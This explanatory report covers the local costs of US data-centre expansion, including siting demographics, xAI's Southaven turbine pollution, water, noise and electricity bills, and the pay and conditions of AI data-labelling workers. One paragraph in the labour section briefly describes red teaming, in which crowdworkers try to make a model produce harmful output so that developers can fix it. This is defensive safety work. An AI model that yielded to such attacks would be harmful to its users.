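Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, used commercial data on 5,105 existing and announced campuses. They grouped the campuses by opening date and compared the average characteristics of tracts that gained a campus with those of tracts that did not. They concluded that data centres do not systematically go to poorer or less white communities, though the results in their appendix are more complicated.

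| Average for census tracts | Gained a site 2010–2023 | Gained a site 2024–2025 | Planned site 2026–2030 | Other tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Median income | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 | about $85,700 |
| Poverty rate | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Rural share of population | 8% | 22% | 41% | about 22% |
| People per square kilometre | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |

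The conclusion about income holds in every period, but the one about race does not hold for 2010–2023, when tracts that gained a data centre were 8 percentage points less white than the others. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, though the smaller gap in 2024–2025 could be. Tracts with planned sites are slightly whiter and much more rural than the rest.

The planned sites also make up most of the total. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues count an average of 65 openings a month for 2026–2030, or about 3,900 campuses, roughly three-quarters of the 5,105. The similar totals in the two studies are therefore misleading, because *Redlining in the Age of AI* describes neighbourhoods that have data centres, while most of the campuses in the other study existed only as announcements in March 2026.

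Many of the announced data centres will never open. If companies built them all, US data centres would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than three times the 606 that the consultancy McKinsey projected. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues assume that the locations of announced sites are representative of where companies will build. This assumption could be wrong if some communities are better than others at stopping projects. For example, if white rural counties block more of them, the population near the sites that open will be less white than the population near the announced sites.

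The type of facility helps explain the change over time. The average capacity of a new data centre rose from 21 megawatts in 2010–2023 to about 100 in 2024–2030, as companies turned to hyperscale sites. One such site, the Stratos Project, would have about 60 buildings on 40,000 acres in rural Utah, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimum Viable Project Architecture*. *Redlining in the Age of AI* separates hyperscale from co-location sites, and Gault reports that most hyperscale sites with large promised benefits are in white rural communities. The smaller urban buildings therefore probably account for much of the racial gap, and their neighbours receive fewer promises of investment.

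The results also depend on what counts as a data centre. Ma counts about 1,300 large, purpose-built data centres in operation by 2024, while the *Nature Cities* study includes 4,283. The neighbours will be more diverse in a count that includes every small building in a city than in a count of large campuses. The tract comparisons also treat a tract with one data centre the same as a tract with twenty. The roughly 3,900 planned campuses would occupy only 705 tracts, an average of more than five in each, so a few places would take a very large share of the construction.

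Both national studies compare whole tracts, a method that Mohai and Saha found misleading for waste sites, so they do not show how many people live close to a data centre. At the average densities in the table, a circle with a one-mile radius (about 8 square kilometres) would contain about 12,500 people around a site from 2010–2023 and 3,100 around a planned one. These figures are rough because a few crowded tracts raise the averages, but they suggest that the typical new site will be much bigger and have far fewer close neighbours than older ones.

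The *Nature Cities* study, which NYU Tandon summarised with the line "The cloud lives downtown," found 97.5 percent of data centres inside metropolitan or micropolitan areas, where about 94 percent of Americans live. This is compatible with this move to the countryside, because these areas consist of whole counties, including their suburbs and farmland, so a data centre in one can still be surrounded by fields. Many existing sites seem to be in suburbs, since the tracts that gained one in 2010–2023 were less densely populated than average but also less rural.

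This suburban pattern may explain why data centres so far have more neighbours of colour but not poorer ones. The Washington region has 610 data centres, 14 percent of the national total in the *Nature Cities* study, and its Virginia suburbs are both diverse and rich. Waste sites, by contrast, tended to have poorer neighbours as well as more neighbours of colour. Averages can still hide poor communities, as Hampton and Nost caution about their own results.

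The racial difference around existing sites is fairly well established, since it appears in comparisons of both tracts and one-mile circles, but its size is less certain. Researchers could learn more by comparing urban tracts only with other urban tracts and by analysing co-location and hyperscale sites separately.

They would also need to examine when residents moved in. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues describe every tract as it was in 2020, even if its data centre opened in 2010. This makes it easy to see how the choice of locations changed, but it cannot show whether a neighbourhood became less white before or after its data centre opened.

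### Whether developers choose communities of colour on purpose

The location studies do not support a claim as strong as the Kapor Foundation's, that developers are "choosing vulnerable communities as sacrifice zones". The foundation, which advocates racial equity in technology, made the claim in a report quoted in the Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*. Dhanaraj Thakur, who co-wrote *Redlining in the Age of AI*, told Gault that he doubted developers were deliberately seeking communities of colour. "It's just how embedded race is with all these other factors," he said.

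Proving that a developer intended to discriminate by race would take documents, testimony or a record of comparable sites in white neighbourhoods that the developer rejected. A map of data centre locations is not enough. Without such evidence, the neighbours of a data centre could lose in court, as the residents in Bullard's Houston case did. As a matter of distributive justice, the burden is unequal whether or not the developer intended it.

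### Augusta and the missing hearing

Officials in Augusta, Georgia, first authorised a 200-acre data centre in 2022 without a public hearing. Zakiya Mabery, who had bought a home in a new development a ten-minute walk away, learned of the $2 billion project only after its approval. She says in ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026) that she would not have bought the home if she had known about the plan. Two-thirds of the people who have moved into the development since she bought her home are Black. Construction began in 2026.

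Many of the residents in the Augusta case moved in after the developer chose the site, so it differs from the usual story of a developer choosing an established Black neighbourhood. A hearing in 2022 could not have included these later arrivals, but it might still have helped them, because a public dispute leaves news reports that home buyers can find.

According to Zoned Out, a database by Harvard University researchers cited by ABC News, communities that had a hearing before construction were on average nearly 80 percent white, while those without one were roughly 60 percent people of colour. Officials blocked 66 percent of projects that had a hearing and approved 80 percent of those that did not.

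This large difference in procedure does not prove that hearings stop data centres, because determined opponents may cause both the hearing and the project's failure. A refusal rate of 66 percent suggests that the database contains mainly disputed projects. Zoning could explain part of the racial difference. Building on farmland usually requires rezoning, which normally involves a hearing, while industrial land in a city may already permit a data centre.

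Other cases in Georgia and California show how much the value of a hearing varies. The Town of Tyrone's *Microsoft Data Center Project Information* describes a Georgia project that went through a regional review and two advertised public hearings before its approval in 2024. In Columbia County, next to Augusta, officials posted signs and published a legal notice about a proposed rezoning, but a critic accused them of "strategic secrecy", according to The Augusta Press' *Columbia County commissioners approve creation of data center ordinance*. A notice can meet legal requirements without reaching many people. In Imperial County, California, protesters chanted so loudly at a March 2026 meeting that officials paused it, according to Paudel's *The AI Data Center Boom, Redlining's Long Shadow, and the Urgent Fight*. The county later let the project proceed, and the City of Imperial sued.

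White rural communities can also lack power here. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues point out that small localities probably have fewer lawyers and planners to negotiate with a large company. But these places sometimes get a direct vote. More than 40 US jurisdictions put data centres on the ballot in November 2026, and ABC News reports that their populations were on average more than 83 percent white and less than 5 percent Black.

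### Colleton County and the project that moved

In 2025 a majority-white county in Georgia blocked a data centre that Eagle Rock Partners wanted to build. The developer then proposed a similar one in Colleton County, South Carolina, where the Black share of the population is nearly twice as high (Mahoney 2026, *Residents Stopped a Data Center*). The site covered 859 acres in the ACE Basin, a large area of wetlands and wildlife. Developers promised around 450 jobs across nine buildings.

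The county's land-use plan marked the area as countryside to preserve. In November 2025, the county council passed an ordinance that would have let the zoning appeals board approve the project in a single vote, without the usual public comment (Nolan, 2025, *ACE Basin Data Center Draws Ire at Zoning Appeals Meeting*). Many of the residents who met at a local church on December 16 had heard of the project only a week earlier. Capital B reports that a pastor whose church is within sight of the land learned of the project from an environmental activist.

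Hundreds of people protested two days later. In January 2026 the council replaced the zoning board's chairman, who reportedly opposed the project, according to *ACE Basin Data Center Drama* (Nolan, 2026). Residents sued the county that month with help from the Southern Environmental Law Center. The county settled in October, agreeing to prohibit data centres across most of its part of the ACE Basin, including the proposed site.

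The move from Georgia is suggestive, but it does not show that the developer chose Colleton because of its Black residents. The developers were working on behalf of the timber company Weyerhaeuser, and utilities were already planning a large gas-fired power plant in the county, so land and electricity could also explain the choice. Eagle Rock Partners also won approval for a site in Twiggs County, Georgia, without a regional review, Government Technology reports. A developer who tries several counties will tend to end up where resistance is weakest, which can burden a community with little power even if the developer never considers who lives there.

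Colleton's residents gained considerable power once they had allies. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) filed its objections for itself and ten other groups, including conservation organisations, the League of Women Voters and a small-business association. Many had an interest in the wetlands, and the exclusion area follows the ACE Basin. A Black community beside an ordinary industrial estate might not attract the same support.

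The dispute over where data centres should go continued after the settlement. In September the county had approved zoning changes that allow them farther north, according to WTMA's *Colleton County leaders OK zoning changes to allow data centers farther north* (2026). Mahoney reports that the planned gas plant also remains a threat to the community.

### Chile and Uruguay

Two disputes over Google data centres in South America were about water supplies that whole cities share. A map of the sites' immediate neighbours would therefore have left out many people at risk who lived far away.

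In 2020, Chilean authorities approved a Google data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality in south-west Santiago, that could have drawn up to 169 litres of groundwater a second. The residents' group MOSACAT campaigned against it during a long drought. In February 2024, Chile's Second Environmental Court partly reversed the approval because officials had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google said it would start the application again with an air-cooled design. Chile had a formal environmental review from the start, but it took a lawsuit to make officials examine the risk that most concerned residents.

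In Uruguay the main obstacle was secrecy. Google planned a data centre in a free-trade zone in Canelones, near the capital, Montevideo. The environment ministry would not say how much water the data centre would use, so the researcher Daniel Pena went to court and in 2023 won access to the figure, which was 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, about as much as 55,000 people use at home. This was during a drought so severe that the state water company was mixing salty water into Montevideo's supply. Google later switched to a smaller, air-cooled design, and in 2024 it announced the start of construction.

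## How data-centre pollution, water use and costs reach residents

Google changed the designs of its data centres in Chile and Uruguay before either could draw the water that residents feared losing. In Southaven, a Mississippi suburb of Memphis, the fight over permits began after the turbines had started running.

The turbines burn natural gas to power Colossus 2, a data centre just across the state line in Tennessee that runs xAI's chatbot Grok. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. Connecting a site this large to the grid can take years, so xAI began bringing in turbines on trailers in August 2025. By May 2026 their combined capacity was about 1.5 gigawatts, comparable to that of the largest nuclear reactor in the United States.

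### How two satellites found the pollution

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. One of these oxides, nitrogen dioxide, can also aggravate asthma. xAI does not publish hourly emissions for its turbines, so Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used TEMPO, a satellite instrument that scans North America every daylight hour, to estimate how many nitrogen dioxide molecules lie above each square centimetre of ground.

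Their calculation compares two places in two periods:

change = (near − far) in 2026 − (near − far) in 2024–2025

"Near" is the average within 5 kilometres of the turbines, and "far" is the average for places 10 to 20 kilometres away, weighted to resemble the near area in land use, traffic and earlier pollution. Subtracting the far average largely removes the effects of regional weather and trends, and subtracting the earlier years' values for the same dates and hours removes pollution that was already there.

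From April to July 2026, the increase was 1.1 quadrillion molecules per square centimetre (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.66), about 49 percent of the earlier average near the turbines. In August and September, the increase was more than twice as large.

A second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, has a longer record, so Qiang and colleagues used it to check whether such rises are common. They compared Southaven with 655 other urban locations and scored each change against that location's usual variation. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82.

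The rise could still have had another cause, but the alternatives explain the evidence poorly. The rise grew as xAI added turbines, extended downwind of them, and was strongest in light winds, when exhaust stays near its source. Two other gas plants in the area would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. Construction at the site before the turbines arrived had no detectable effect.

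The satellites measure nitrogen dioxide through the whole lower atmosphere, not just at street level, where people breathe it. A monitor on the ground nearby would show how much reaches them, but the nearest official monitors that were recently active are 25 and 28 kilometres away. The closer one, in Tennessee, had reported no data for 2026 by May.

### The hotspot and the deaths

Qiang and colleagues defined the hotspot as the area where the increase was at least 0.5 quadrillion molecules per square centimetre. About 116,000 people live there, two-thirds of them in Tennessee.

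| | Black residents | Residents in poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 76% | 27% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | 52% | 18% |
| DeSoto County, Mississippi | 33% | 10% |

On the Tennessee side, 93 percent of residents are Black, which implies a share of roughly 44 percent on the Mississippi side. A study limited to Mississippi, which allowed the turbines, would therefore have missed most of the racial gap.

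To estimate deaths, the researchers first calculated the turbines' nitrogen oxide emissions from a list of the turbines, each model's emission rate and the hours it ran. The total was 216 kilograms an hour, or about 1,900 metric tons a year. They then used a computer model to estimate how the gases turned into fine particles and spread across the country. Using a standard relation between particles and mortality, they estimated about 4.4 premature deaths a year, valued at $49 million. A second air-quality model gave 6.0 deaths, and using a more recent study of how particles affect mortality raised the main estimate to 8.5.

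Just 18 percent of the deaths occur in Mississippi, while 35 percent occur in Tennessee and 47 percent in the rest of the country. Only half occur within about 150 kilometres of the turbines, because the particles take hours to form.

Residents of the hotspot breathe more nitrogen dioxide, but most of the estimated deaths occur elsewhere, beyond the plume that satellites can detect. Tennessee and Mississippi together account for about 2.3 of the 4.4 deaths, and the hotspot covers only a small part of each state. Reuters' headline, *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026), fits the local nitrogen dioxide pollution well, but it would be a mistake to assume that the people who die have the same racial make-up as the hotspot.

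The death toll also leaves out much of the local harm, including childhood asthma from nitrogen dioxide and the effects of ozone and of particles that the turbines emit directly. A few deaths a year is far below any legal threshold for catastrophe, and deaths are probably not the most useful measure of harm to the hotspot's 30,100 children.

### How "temporary" turbines avoid controls

A company normally needs a permit before it builds a major source of air pollution. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines were exempt. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The 12-month limit applied to each turbine, not to the site. Under the state's latest order, most of the dirtier turbines may stay until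 some time between March and July 2027, when the fleet will have been there for nearly two years.

The exemption particularly affects selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, turning most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Turbines without SCR generated 78 percent of the fleet's electricity and 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting SCR to all of these turbines would prevent about 88 percent of the deaths.

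Whether SCR looks worth buying depends on how long the calculation runs and whose deaths it includes. These are the ratios of benefits to costs for a new turbine:

| Period counted | Damage counted | Benefits ÷ costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | All states | 0.18 |
| 2 years | All states | 0.33–0.34 |
| 30 years | All states | 1.49–1.62 |
| 30 years | Mississippi only | 0.27–0.29 |

The benefits of selective catalytic reduction (SCR) take nine or ten years to match its cost. If regulators consider only a turbine's current stay, it can fail the cost-benefit test at one site after another and never get SCR, even though it runs for decades. The company that leases out these turbines writes off their cost over 25 years. Qiang and colleagues therefore want emission standards to follow each turbine from site to site. Counting deaths in other states would not be enough, because the benefit-cost ratio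 for a one-year stay is low even when it includes them all.

SCR is practical on mobile turbines, since 14 in the Southaven fleet already have it. Tennessee's permit for Colossus 1, xAI's older data centre in Memphis, requires it on 15 turbines of a model that xAI also uses in Southaven. Mississippi's order ends permission for the turbines with SCR first, at the end of 2026, so the turbines still authorised in January 2027 will be about 16 percent dirtier on average.

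In the main model, xAI's fleet does about as much total health damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, where coal plants still emit sulphur dioxide and particles. This counts in xAI's favour, because waiting for a grid connection might have saved few lives overall, although it would have kept the nitrogen dioxide away from south Memphis.

### The lawsuits

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups take polluters to court. The NAACP asked for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it asked the judge to stop the turbines. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down*, the organisation said members nearby were losing sleep and spending less time in their gardens.

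xAI replied that it had relied on the regulator's letter. It also argued that such lawsuits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. The Justice Department took xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on grounds of national security. In a brief to the appeals court, xAI wrote that the US military "relies on Grok for targeting operations", as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the judge too, citing about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

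In October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the lawsuit. On October 30, Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but held that the court did not have to agree. She also held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

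The regulator has not changed its approach. It told Mississippi Today that it is not a party to the case, that the order does not bind it, and that it will make sure its policies comply once the litigation ends (Rozier, 2026, *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*). SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) reports that xAI had switched off 11 turbines by the end of August, but in July the company said that removing them all would take a year.

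A permanent plant is going up at the same site. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in November the state's permit board upheld a permit for the plant's 41 turbines. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and continuous monitoring, so the air should improve if the permanent turbines replace the temporary ones.

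The lawsuit is especially important for procedural justice on the Tennessee side of the hotspot, because residents there do not vote in Mississippi and Mississippi's regulator does not answer to them.

### National health estimates

Southaven is an extreme case, since most data centres buy power from the grid and much of their pollution comes from power plants that may be far away. In *The Unpaid Toll*, first released in December 2024, Yuelin Han and colleagues estimated the health effects of data centres' pollution nationwide. They worked out which power plants would supply the data centres, added emissions from backup generators, and used a federal screening model to convert the pollution into illness and death in each county. They projected that by 2030 the health cost could exceed $20 billion a year, with about 1,300 premature deaths.

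That projection depends heavily on how fast data centres grow and how much coal the grid still burns. Han and colleagues also estimated that the burden per household could be 200 times as high in the worst-affected communities as in the least affected. That ratio compares the two extremes, so it does not measure the usual gap between poor and rich places. It does suggest that people near an old coal plant can suffer more harm to their health than people near the data centre it supplies. A 2026 working paper by the economist Nicholas Muller estimates the cost of damage from greenhouse gases as well as air pollution. A combined total is more useful for judging the industry than for judging the harm to its neighbours, because climate damage is worldwide.

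Backup generators are a more local source of pollution. Most run on diesel, and operators use them during tests and power cuts. Han and colleagues assumed that Virginia's generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow, and estimated the health cost at $220 million to $300 million a year across several states. Virginia's legislative audit commission (JLARC) was less concerned in its 2024 review of the industry, which found that the generators produced less than 4 percent of northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions. The two findings are compatible because a small share of the pollution in a populous region can still have a large health cost. That cost would rise quickly if operators ran the generators more often to relieve a strained grid.

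### Water

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, which is less than the country's public water systems withdraw in half a day. The power plants that supplied them used about 12 times as much.

Data centres can use a large share of a community's water even though their national total is small. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents learned this only after the city gave up a 13-month legal fight to keep the figure from a newspaper. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that about two-thirds of the data centres built or planned since 2022 were in places already short of water.

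It can be hard to prove that a data centre caused a particular water shortage. In Newton County, Georgia, a couple told the New York Times in 2025 that their well had begun to fail after Meta started building nearby. Meta commissioned a groundwater study, which concluded that its data centre was unlikely to be responsible. The couple had no comparable study, and few households could afford one. People whose taps still work can also end up paying more, because a utility that needs new pipes or treatment plants usually raises its rates.

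Air cooling saves water at the data centre but generally uses more electricity. If that electricity comes from gas or coal, residents of a dry area benefit from the saved water, but people near the power plant are exposed to more air pollution.

Construction can also pollute water. Rozier reports that Mississippi inspectors found xAI had started work on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits meant to protect streams from runoff. One site borders a creek and had no protection for its storm drains. xAI told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, which is small compared with the $20 billion data centre it plans there.

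### Noise

Residents near data centres often complain of a constant hum. In *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, Bray and Dominici (2026) searched medical databases, public records and news archives. They found no peer-reviewed study of how data-centre noise affects health, and no peer-reviewed sound measurements for any named site.

The available noise readings range from 39 to above 70 decibels, but they were taken at different distances and with different instruments, and many come from residents' own meters. In Southaven, a proposed class action alleges noise above 70 decibels at the edge of residential properties, while the mayor's readings ranged from 39 to 70. He says the site now complies with the noise limit, but residents dispute this.

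Standard noise measurements may also understate the low-frequency sound that residents hear. Sound meters normally report A-weighted decibels, which give little weight to low frequencies because the human ear is less sensitive to them. Cooling fans and transformers produce a lot of low-frequency sound, which travels far, bends around barriers and passes through walls. A data centre can therefore meet its noise limit while people indoors still hear a drone. At a turbine-powered site in Loudoun County, Virginia, an official measured 51 to 53 decibels at a property line where the limit was 55, yet residents reported a hum and vibration.

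Some of these problems can be fixed. Amazon fitted new fans at its data centres beside the Great Oak subdivision in Virginia, which residents say cost about $30 million, and the noise fell by roughly 10 decibels. Low-frequency noise remained, and the county moved towards limits that give it more weight.

### How grid costs reach household bills

A data centre's pollution and noise weaken with distance, but even households that have never heard of it can end up paying for it. The cost usually reaches their utility bills in four steps.

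1. A utility builds power plants and lines to meet the demand it expects.
2. State regulators let it recover the cost from customers over several decades, with a profit.
3. They divide the cost among households, businesses and industry, often according to each group's share of electricity use at the busiest times.
4. The utility spreads the households' share over the electricity they use.

Suppose a utility has a million household customers and a grid that costs $1 billion a year. Households account for half of peak demand, so they pay $500 million. A data centre then adds a quarter to peak demand, which cuts the households' share to 40 percent. If the new plants and lines cost $200 million a year, households pay 40 percent of $1.2 billion, or $480 million, and each saves $20 a year. If they cost $300 million, households pay $520 million, or $20 more each than before.

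A data centre lowers bills when the utility can serve it cheaply, for example with spare capacity, and raises them when the utility needs new equipment that costs more than the old. This may explain why the evidence seems to conflict. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. They attributed much of the recent increase to other causes, such as ageing equipment, storms, wildfires and gas prices.

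Spare capacity has since become scarce in some regions. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–2025 to about $270 for 2025–2026. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the later auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centres, including some not yet built. Since many announced data centres will never open, customers could pay for plants to serve demand that does not appear. A state rule that makes each data centre pay for its own connection would not prevent this, because the auction price applies to everyone.

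JLARC found that Virginia's data centres were paying their full share of costs under existing rates, but it expected their growth to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household bill by 2040, before inflation. The higher figure is $444 a year, or 2.2 percent of a $20,000 income and less than 0.4 percent of a $120,000 one. Poorer households use somewhat less electricity, but the difference is much smaller than the sixfold difference between those incomes. Many also rent, so they cannot insulate the walls or replace an old heater. An equal dollar increase is therefore an unequal burden in the sense of vulnerability, even if it does not depend on who lives near the data centre.

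A contract can shift these costs back to the data centre, but only until it expires. In Richland Parish, a poor rural area of Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building gas plants for a very large Meta data centre. Meta's original contract was for 15 years, but gas plants commonly run for 30 or more. According to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026), Entergy officials have backed away from the company's promise that other customers would not pay for the project.

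### Who gets the taxes and jobs

Data centres can bring large benefits, especially to local governments. Officials in Loudoun County, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, estimate that the industry pays $26 in tax for every dollar of public services it uses. The money supports schools and has helped the county cut its property tax rate. Loudoun is also one of the richest counties in the United States, so its residents would have had good schools without this money.

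A poor county has more to gain from the same revenue, provided it has not waived it. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Local governments often add their own discounts.

Most data-centre jobs are temporary. JLARC found that a typical large data centre in Virginia employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running, roughly half of them contractors. Meta forecast 5,000 construction workers and at least 500 permanent jobs for Richland Parish, which has about 20,000 residents. If residents got those 500 jobs, they would make a big difference to a place that size. Specialist builders often come from elsewhere and rent rooms while they work, which benefits landlords at tenants' expense.

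The Southaven turbines and the $20 billion data centre planned nearby add to Mississippi's tax base, but two-thirds of the hotspot's residents live in Tennessee. Memphis does get revenue from the data centres on its side of the state line. In 2025 its city council voted to set aside a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI for neighbourhoods within five miles of the company's first data centre there. The money could pay for parks or home repairs, but it gives Memphis no power to require SCR on the turbines in Mississippi.

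## The workers who label data and screen harmful content

The work of teaching AI systems to recognise abuse is less visible than a data centre. The people who do it often work for a contractor in another country, under agreements that forbid them to discuss it. They bear a safety burden directly, because a filter can block violent material for users only after someone else has read or watched examples of it.

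### One task, from OpenAI to Nairobi

In late 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI wanted a program that could detect descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, because its models had learned from text on the internet and sometimes reproduced the worst of it. OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, an outsourcing company with headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi. TIME magazine published the details in January 2023.

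1. OpenAI sent Sama a batch of passages, many of them describing abuse in graphic detail.
2. One of about three dozen workers in Nairobi read the passage and marked what kind of harm it described.
3. Better-paid colleagues, called quality analysts, checked the labels.
4. OpenAI used the labelled passages to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a new piece of text is to belong to each category.
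5. Engineers could then use the classifier to remove similar text from training data, or to block it before it reached a user.

Workers told TIME that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them more than 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for this work, and the workers took home $1.32 to $2.00 of that, or 11 to 16 percent. Sama replied that its rate also covered offices, benefits, team leaders and quality analysts, so the difference was not all profit. Still, higher wages would have cost OpenAI very little. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, and doubling a take-home wage of $1.50 for those hours would have cost $24,000.

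Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It had collected 1,400 images for OpenAI in a trial project, and some showed the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI said it had never asked for illegal images. The workers no longer had to read about abuse, but most moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70, and others lost their jobs.

### What each kind of work adds to safety

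A filter learns to recognize cruel text from labelled examples. It also needs examples of harmless text that looks similar, such as a news report about a massacre, or it will block that too. Someone has to read both kinds to label them, and developers need more labelled text to measure the finished filter's mistakes.

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 labelled passages to train a filter for harmful content, and has three people read each one to settle disagreements. At 200 passages a shift, the 30,000 readings take 150 shifts. The developer can then run the filter for millions of users without anyone reading those passages again. Labelling is therefore a very efficient safety measure, but it concentrates exposure to the harmful content in a few dozen people.

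Preference rating teaches a model which answers people want. A worker sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, following instructions that may tell her to prefer a refusal to advice on making a weapon. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They commonly assume that if answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the chance that a rater prefers A is

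P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being the one a worker prefers. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88 percent. The developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the workers' choices as well as possible, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If workers have to rush, their mistakes become part of what the chatbot learns.

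In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people try to make a model produce something harmful, and developers use the successful attacks to improve it. For a 2022 Anthropic study, 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, with about 50 of the workers making roughly four-fifths of them. The workers could choose their own subjects, which gave them more control than the labellers in Nairobi had. But a good tester still has to think up harmful requests and read the replies.

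Content screening, or moderation, means deciding whether posts may stay on a platform such as Facebook. Its immediate purpose is to protect users. The decisions also become training data for automated detection systems, as Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. Of the 78 moderators they surveyed, 18 had also labelled data.

### How pay is set and what lowers it

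Outsourcing companies with offices usually pay monthly salaries and bonuses. Online platforms more often pay a piece rate, which is a fixed sum per task, and treat workers as self-employed. A platform worker may earn nothing while she waits for tasks, studies new instructions or takes a qualifying test. She can also lose the payment for a finished task if the client rejects it. A fair comparison between jobs therefore needs the effective hourly wage:

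effective hourly wage = earnings ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Suppose a platform pays 10 cents a task and a worker completes 400 tasks in 20 hours. If the client accepts them all, she earns $40, or $2 an hour. If the client rejects 40, she earns $36. If she also spent six hours waiting and two hours training, she worked 28 hours, and her effective wage was $1.29 an hour before paying for electricity and internet.

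*Life After Meta* (2026), by the wage-data organization WageIndicator, reports a survey of Kenyan data workers run with the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group. In the month before the survey, men earned an average of 26,107 shillings (about $200) from their main platform or outsourcing company, and women earned 21,850. After an adjustment for hours, 94 percent of women and 72 percent of men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage legally covers their work. Only two in ten men and no women earned WageIndicator's "living tariff", which covers living costs and the expenses of self-employed work.

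The women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work that month. That much unpaid work lowers the effective hourly wage by 9 percent for someone with 195 paid hours, about a full-time month in Kenya, and by 25 percent for someone who found only 60 paid hours.

The survey had only 57 responses, all from volunteers, so a few people could change these percentages considerably. It also took place during mass layoffs, which probably helps explain why nine in ten respondents worried about their future.

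Unpaid time is a problem in rich countries too. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for a 2025 report. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and fewer than a third said they received pay when no tasks were available. Eight unpaid hours a week would cut the median worker's effective wage to $11.76. These respondents also volunteered for the survey, and a union may reach more dissatisfied workers than satisfied ones.

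Salaried workers can lose pay because of scores they cannot check. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of this from five former employees of Sama and the French outsourcing company Teleperformance, who requested their records under European data protection law. The law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and it can cover workers in Africa if the company handles their data in Europe. Four of the five received contracts or appointment letters. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 percent of monthly gross pay for meeting targets, but the contracts did not specify the targets.

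In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), former moderators say their employers put them "on the bench" for months without pay but expected them to stay available. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, also surveyed workers but does not say how many responded, so its article is evidence that this happens but not of how often.

Companies usually reply that they pay at least the local minimum. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, told AFP (2025) that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Whether its workers' effective wage meets the minimum depends on how many unpaid hours they work. Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum, according to the Associated Press (2026). This is about right for Facebook moderators. The two Sama workers in the audit received 60,000 shillings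 a month in salary and allowance, and in 2022 the minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi was about 15,200.

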